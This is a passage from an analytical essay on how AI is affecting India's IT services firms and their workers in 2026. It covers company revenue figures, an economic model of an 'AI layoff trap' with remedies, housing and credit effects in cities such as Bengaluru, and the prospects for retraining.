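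*The Economist* came to a similar view in August 2026. The headline of its article, *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), is cheerful, but according to the subheading, AI is making life harder for many graduates. A day after the article appeared in *The Straits Times*, Semafor's *India’s IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that several large employers had cut their headcount by as much as 6% that year. Mehra's distinction mostly reconciles the two headlines, since one is about companies and the other is about their staff.

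### Results up to September 2026

India's software services exports still grew in FY26, rising 8.2% to $221.4 billion, according to central bank data reported by Huxiu. IT services exports rose 12%, while BPO exports hardly grew. Huxiu credits part of the increase to global capability centres, so the outsourcing firms did less well than these figures suggest.

Revenue also grew faster than headcount. Nasscom estimates that the whole sector's revenue rose 6.1% and its workforce 2.2%, so revenue per employee rose nearly 4%, though ordinary inflation could account for much of that. HCLTech and Coforge, a smaller rival, are clearer cases. Vijayakumar said that HCLTech had grown 4-5% over a couple of years without adding staff, and Kashish calculates that Coforge increased its revenue by about 30% in FY26 and its employee costs by only about 20%. Both firms fit EY's claim about growth without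 extra hiring better than they fit Gaurav Vasu's description of a largely linear industry.

The results for July to September 2026 were weak but not disastrous. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Growth is over the previous quarter and, for the first three firms, excludes exchange-rate changes.

| | Revenue growth | AI revenue | Company forecast |
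|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 0.5% | $3.1 billion a year, over 10% of the total | none |
| Infosys | 1.2% | 10.5% of the total | 1-2% for FY27 |
| HCLTech | 2.3% | $876 million a year, "advanced AI" only | 2.5-4% for FY27 |
| Wipro | flat | no comparable figure | -1.5% to 0.5% for October-December |

According to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Tech Mahindra did better, growing 7.2%, presumably over a year earlier. Before its October cut, Infosys had forecast 1.5-3% for the year, and it had already trimmed its forecast in July. HCLTech raised the bottom of its range from 1% to 2.5%.

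AI revenue is rising quickly at firms whose total revenue is barely changing. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research concludes in HFS Research's *AI grows, but IT top line still lags* (2026) that the industry is "reporting substitution and calling it momentum". Infosys's figures support this. For every $100 of revenue in the June quarter, $8.20 came from AI and $91.80 from everything else. Three months later, on the same scale, total revenue was $101.20, with about $10.60 from AI and $90.60 from everything else. Non-AI revenue therefore fell by about 1.3% in a quarter, a rate of roughly 5% a year. The same calculation for TCS, whose AI revenue rose from about $2.6 billion a year to $3.1 billion, also gives a fall of about 1.3%.

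These estimates are rough because the firms decide what counts as AI revenue. If a firm adds AI tools to an old maintenance contract and counts it as AI work, its older business appears to shrink even though the firm has lost no work. HCLTech is also an exception, since its advanced AI revenue rose by about $48 million in the quarter and its total revenue by at least $70 million, so the rest of its business grew too.

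Weak demand explains some of the slowdown and some of the fall in hiring. Analysts at BNP Paribas, who reviewed the results of 15 firms, also blame AI. They write that clients are demanding their share of the productivity gains, which is shrinking the firms' older business. According to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026), they expect FY27 revenue, excluding acquisitions, to "trail FY26". Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs is more sceptical about AI's effect so far. He told Business Standard that there was "no material evidence" of changes to the firms' operating, financial or talent models.

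How far revenue falls depends on how fast new AI work grows and how fast the old work disappears. Suppose a firm gets 10% of its revenue from AI, and this part grows 30% a year, the top of HCLTech's target range for its AI-native services. If the rest shrinks by 5% a year, total revenue dips by about 2% over two years and passes its starting level in the fourth. If the rest shrinks by 10% a year, total revenue falls by about 12% and is still below its starting level after five years. The large firms are currently close to the first case. Bigger discounts at contract renewal would move them towards the second, and clients can ask for such discounts as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks.

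## What lost IT wages would do to the wider economy

In January 2017, Kaul cited the fact that machines don't buy anything as a reason to doubt that robots would take most jobs. By June 2026, he saw the same fact as the main danger of replacing people with AI.

### Say's law and the robots that don't buy cars

Kaul (2017), in *Why Robots Are Not Going to Screw Humans*, a column for Equitymaster, responded to several alarming forecasts, including one from HfS Research that Indian IT companies would lose about 640,000 jobs to automation by 2021. He asked who would buy the robots' products if people had no income, and how the companies using robots would then survive. He retold a story in which Henry Ford II showed the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated car factory and asked how he would get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asked in return how Ford would get them to buy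 his cars.

Kaul was right to doubt the HfS forecast. The industry grew from about 3.8 million employees in 2016, according to Nasscom figures in Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs*, to about 5.8 million in FY25.

Kaul's reasoning was weaker. He relied on Say's law, which the French businessman Jean-Baptiste Say put forward in the early 19th century. The law holds that whatever a buyer pays for a product becomes somebody's income, as wages, interest, profit or rent, so production generates enough income to buy everything that firms make. Suppose a car sells for $20,000, of which $5,000 goes to factory workers. If robots replace the workers at no cost, the $5,000 becomes profit and total income is still $20,000. Sales fall only if the company's owners spend less of that money than the workers did. Even then, companies might go ahead with layoffs that hurt them all, because each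 decides for itself.

Kaul also expected governments to make it hard for companies to replace people. Indian governments have done little so far. Outlook India reports that unions got the labour department to look into the TCS layoffs, but Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, called them a business decision that needed no government intervention.

### The layoff trap

In June 2026, Kaul related AI job cuts to the fallacy of composition. One spectator who stands up at a cricket match sees better, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone sees better. Similarly, a firm that replaces 1,000 employees with AI saves their wages and loses few customers, since those employees bought most things from other firms. If all firms do this, they all lose customers.

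For the details, Kaul relies on a mathematical model by two American business researchers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, imagine an industry of N identical firms. One worker does each task for a wage w, and AI could do it for less, saving the firm s. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and k measures how quickly that cost rises. Workers who lose their jobs recover a share η of their pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product, while owners spend none of theirs on it. Each automated task then costs the industry this much in sales:

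**ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w**

The firms split the market equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Their combined profit would be highest at a lower share, (s − ℓ)/k.

The paper illustrates this with seven firms. In dollars, suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales, $5 of it borne by the firm. Switching a task to AI costs nothing at first, but the cost rises by $1 with every percentage point of tasks automated. Because the firm counts only its $5 share of the lost sales, it stops when the next task would cost $65 to switch, at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count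 the whole $35 and stop at 35%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that 65% is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. A firm that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would miss out on the savings. Firms therefore choose 65% even though they can all foresee the result. The gap between 65% and 35% would be wider with more firms, and a monopolist would have no gap.

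In this example, the firms' profit, averaged over all tasks, is about $1.60 higher than without AI, but it would be $6.10 higher if they had stopped automating at 35%. Workers do much worse, as their income falls to about 55% of its old level, rather than the 76% it would be if the firms had stopped at 35%. The firms end up worse off than before AI only under harsher assumptions, for instance if switching tasks to AI costs nothing and each automated task loses the industry more in sales than it saves in costs.

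The predicted loss of demand depends largely on the assumption that owners buy nothing from the industry. If they spent half of each $70 saving on its product, as workers do with their pay, they would replace the missing $35, leaving aside the cost of switching to AI. Firms would still automate too much for their own good, 61% instead of 35%, but they would keep that demand. The model also keeps output constant, so when spending falls, prices fall, and people who still have an income get the same goods for less. The authors concede that they understate the benefit of cheaper goods when AI raises output.

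They test six remedies. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Remedy | Share each firm automates | Best share for all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| A basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| A tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| An agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for the others | 35% |
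| A tax of $30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income and a profits tax change how much money firms and households have, but not whether a firm profits from automating one more task. The $30 tax works because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose. Retraining narrows the gap mainly by making automation less harmful, as do benefits paid only to people who lost their jobs.

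### Why the trap fits Indian IT badly

The trap arises only if workers buy what their industry sells. Indian IT firms sell mostly abroad, and a laid-off programmer in Bengaluru wouldn't have been a customer for Infosys's software maintenance anyway. In the model, λ is then close to zero, and the share of tasks that each firm automates is also the best share for all of them together. So Kaul's warning that firms will collectively regret cutting jobs doesn't apply to the IT firms themselves. Kaul partly concedes this when he notes that workers don't necessarily buy from the firms that employ them.

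Lost IT wages would mean less business for landlords, shops, taxi drivers and lenders in the cities where the IT firms operate. They can't influence the firms' decisions, and the firms lose nothing by ignoring them.

Some of the lost income would also leave India. When an IT firm uses AI and gives a foreign client a 20% discount, the client keeps the savings, and part of the remaining revenue goes to the AI supplier. Less income would reach Bengaluru, even if total income does not fall, as Say argued. India would earn fewer dollars too. NDTV's *Today's Your Last Working Day* describes a Citrini Research scenario in which IT exports weaken and the rupee falls sharply by 2028, though Citrini calls it a stress test, not a forecast.

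An automation tax, the only remedy that works fully in the model, is hard to use in India. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that such a tax in a single country could push automation offshore. If India taxed its IT firms this way, their prices would rise, and clients could move the work elsewhere or use AI themselves.

### How much pay is at stake

The missing graduate jobs have had little effect on the national economy so far. If the industry hires 120,000 fewer graduates than in a usual year, at 400,000 rupees each, the lost pay is 48 billion rupees, or about $530 million. Household consumption is nearly 60% of India's GDP, according to Outlook Business' *How AI’s Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India*, which makes it roughly $2.5 trillion. The lost pay is about 0.02% of that, and less if the graduates find other work. The annual loss grows if the hiring shortfall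 continues, because the graduates who weren't hired in earlier years would still have been earning.

Some estimates of the drop in hiring are far too high. The fund manager Saurabh Mukherjea tells Outlook India that IT services companies used to hire 1.5 million decent engineers a year and now hire almost none. The 1.5 million figure is more than six times the 240,000 graduates the industry usually hired from campuses a year.

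Total IT pay is still growing, but more slowly. The industry's employee costs rose 5% in 2024-25, compared with 19% in 2022-23, according to the rating agency CareEdge, cited in Outlook Business. CareEdge attributes the slowdown to small raises and flat headcount. A 5% rise barely exceeds inflation, so shops in the IT cities can no longer count on IT workers having more to spend each year.

In the worse of two scenarios in NITI Aayog's roadmap, India's tech workforce falls from 7.5-8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. Assuming an average salary of a million rupees a year, the loss of 1.5 million jobs would reduce pay by about $17 billion a year, equal to 0.7% of national consumption. India could absorb that over several years, but a few cities would bear most of it.

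Other people's jobs depend on IT pay too. Nasscom and the research firm Crisil estimated in 2007 that every IT job supported about four others, many of them held by people with only a school education, such as drivers, cooks and security guards. The estimate is old and Nasscom had a reason to make it large, but even if each IT job supported only one other, that would double the number of people affected.

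### Housing and credit in the IT cities

The effect on these cities should be easiest to see in housing. Bajpai (2026), in *Bengaluru House Sales*, a Hindi article for Business Standard, attributes 65-80% of Bengaluru's housing demand to IT and related services. He reports that fears about AI had not reduced sales by June.

Property consultants disagree about how home sales changed in April to June 2026. PropTiger, a housing broker, found that sales fell 9.2% from a year earlier in Bengaluru and 20.8% in Pune but rose 14.6% in Hyderabad, according to Hindustan Times' *How tech layoffs and job concerns are hitting sub-₹1 crore housing sales* (2026). Outlook Money reports that ANAROCK found growth of 1% in Bengaluru and 2% in Hyderabad. PropEquity found that sales across nine cities rose 19%, led by Bengaluru and Hyderabad. These figures can be used to argue either that AI is hurting these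 cities or that it isn't.

Housing sales over longer periods support the optimists, at least in Bengaluru. From January to September, sales in seven cities rose 6%, with Bengaluru and Chennai growing fastest and Pune falling slightly, according to the consultancy JLL's figures in Hindustan Times' *Housing sales rise 6% in the first nine months of 2026* (2026). *Housing Sales Value Up 11% in H1 2026; Bengaluru Leads Growth* (2026) reports the broker Nuvama's estimates that the value of sales rose 37% in Bengaluru and 13% in Pune in the first half of the year. Bengaluru has more unsold homes, which builders would need 5.5 quarters to sell at the current pace, up from 4.6 a year earlier. But Akila News (2026), a Gujarati news site, attributes this to a rush of new projects while sales held steady.

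NBM&CW's *91,729 Homes Sold Across Top 8 Cities in Q2 2026* reports PropTiger's view that layoffs and AI-related restructuring hurt demand for homes under 10 million rupees (about $110,000) in Bengaluru, Pune and Hyderabad. PropTiger also blames the approaching monsoon and the US-Iran conflict, and doesn't say how much each contributed. Estate agents told NDTV that some tech workers were postponing purchases or choosing cheaper homes, which NDTV calls a change in behaviour "rather than a collapse in demand".

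Global capability centres explain part of Bengaluru's strength, since an engineer who moves from Infosys to a foreign bank's centre still pays rent in the city. *Bengaluru Leads Housing Sales Surge as Indian Realty Market Stabilizes* (2026) reports that PropTiger credited startups and these centres when the city's home sales rose 33% in the first quarter. The centres also filled offices, and ICRA found that occupancy of Bengaluru's best office space rose from 88.5% in March 2024 to 90.8% by September 2025.

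Home sales are also a poor test of Kaul's claim about freshers, because few 22-year-olds buy a flat. If firms stop hiring graduates, demand for shared rental rooms should fall years before demand for new homes does. Outlook India reports that demand for paying-guest rooms in Bengaluru dropped suddenly in 2025 and that owners blamed the IT sector. This fits Kaul's argument better than any of the sales figures do, though the evidence is only what landlords told a newspaper.

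Debt could make layoffs more damaging. Non-mortgage retail lending has nearly tripled since March 2019, according to Reserve Bank of India figures in Outlook Business. Private banks' bad retail loans grew from 264 billion rupees in 2021 to 365 billion in 2025. Lending was growing quickly too, so the rise doesn't prove that a larger share of borrowers stopped paying. These are also national figures that include many people outside IT. Mukherjea has heard that some IT employees borrow heavily when they expect to lose their jobs, while they still have a salary to show the bank, and if many do this, lenders will discover the problem late.

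### Whether new jobs will replace the lost pay

In the layoff model, much depends on η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. If they recover all of it, the trap disappears, and if their new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little. Optimists in effect expect η to reach one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers laid off in past waves suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

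Economic history supports the optimists over longer periods. NITI Aayog points out that the printing press put scribes out of work but created jobs for printers, editors and bookbinders. Indian workers went on strike against computers because they feared typists and filing clerks would lose their jobs, but India then built a software industry that employs millions.

Kaul tells much the same history in his April 2026 essay. Railways and cars ended the work of carriage drivers, horse breeders and the people who cleared manure from the streets, but created jobs in factories, on the railways and in road building. He disagrees with the optimists about who gets the new jobs and when. In his interview with Newslaundry, he says they don't go to the "same people who are losing their jobs". A 50-year-old carriage driver, for example, would have gained little from a car factory that opened ten years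 later in another town. Kaul also says in the interview that he doesn't know whether the new jobs will appear as the old ones disappear.

Kaul objects to the usual answer, retraining, because nobody tells a 23-year-old data analyst what to retrain for. In the June column, he adds the writer Richard Susskind's point that a course can only prepare people for what AI can't do today. METR's latest measurements strengthen this objection. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during a one-year course. Kaul also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who says nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted jobs such as telegrapher or locomotive engineer. The same uncertainty means pessimists can't be sure that new jobs won't come.

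In a roadmap written with the consultancy BCG and Nasscom, NITI Aayog proposes an India AI Talent Mission to teach AI in schools and universities, attract foreign specialists and retrain current employees. It lists new jobs workers could retrain for, such as ethical AI specialist, who checks systems for bias, and sentiment intelligence analyst, who studies customers' emotions. In its better scenario, India has 10 million tech jobs by 2031 instead of 6 million, and 3.1 million customer-service jobs instead of 1.8 million.

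The 10 million figure looks optimistic even on NITI Aayog's own assumptions. It expects IT services revenue to grow 3-9% a year and revenue per employee to grow 5-8%. If revenue grows 9% and revenue per employee grows 5%, the 7.75 million jobs of 2023 become about 10.4 million by 2031. If revenue per employee grows 8% instead, they become 8.3 million. At the 6.1% revenue growth that Nasscom estimates for FY26, the range is 6.7 to 8.4 million, so the workforce might shrink or grow a little. The calculation is rough, because NITI Aayog also counts tech staff in other industries, but it shows that training alone won't produce 10 million jobs and that clients also have to buy much more.

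The roadmap's examples show how difficult retraining could be. Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune, mostly designs and runs tests, which AI can now do. The parts of testing that still need people, such as analysing what a client requires, usually go to more senior staff. Aman, who answers first-line support requests in Chennai, could move up to harder cases. Both would in effect need a promotion, and IT firms have far fewer senior jobs than junior ones. An existing scheme with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships, but NITI Aayog admits that few completed them.

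India also struggled to find work for graduates long before generative AI. About 40% of graduates aged 15 to 25 are unemployed, and 20% of those aged 25 to 29, according to an Azim Premji University report that Outlook India cites. The rate for young graduates has hardly changed in four decades, a period that includes the whole IT boom. Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026) therefore calls for productive jobs outside farming as well as AI training. The lower rate among older graduates suggests that many eventually find work, but those who would once have joined an IT firm may find it years later and earn less.
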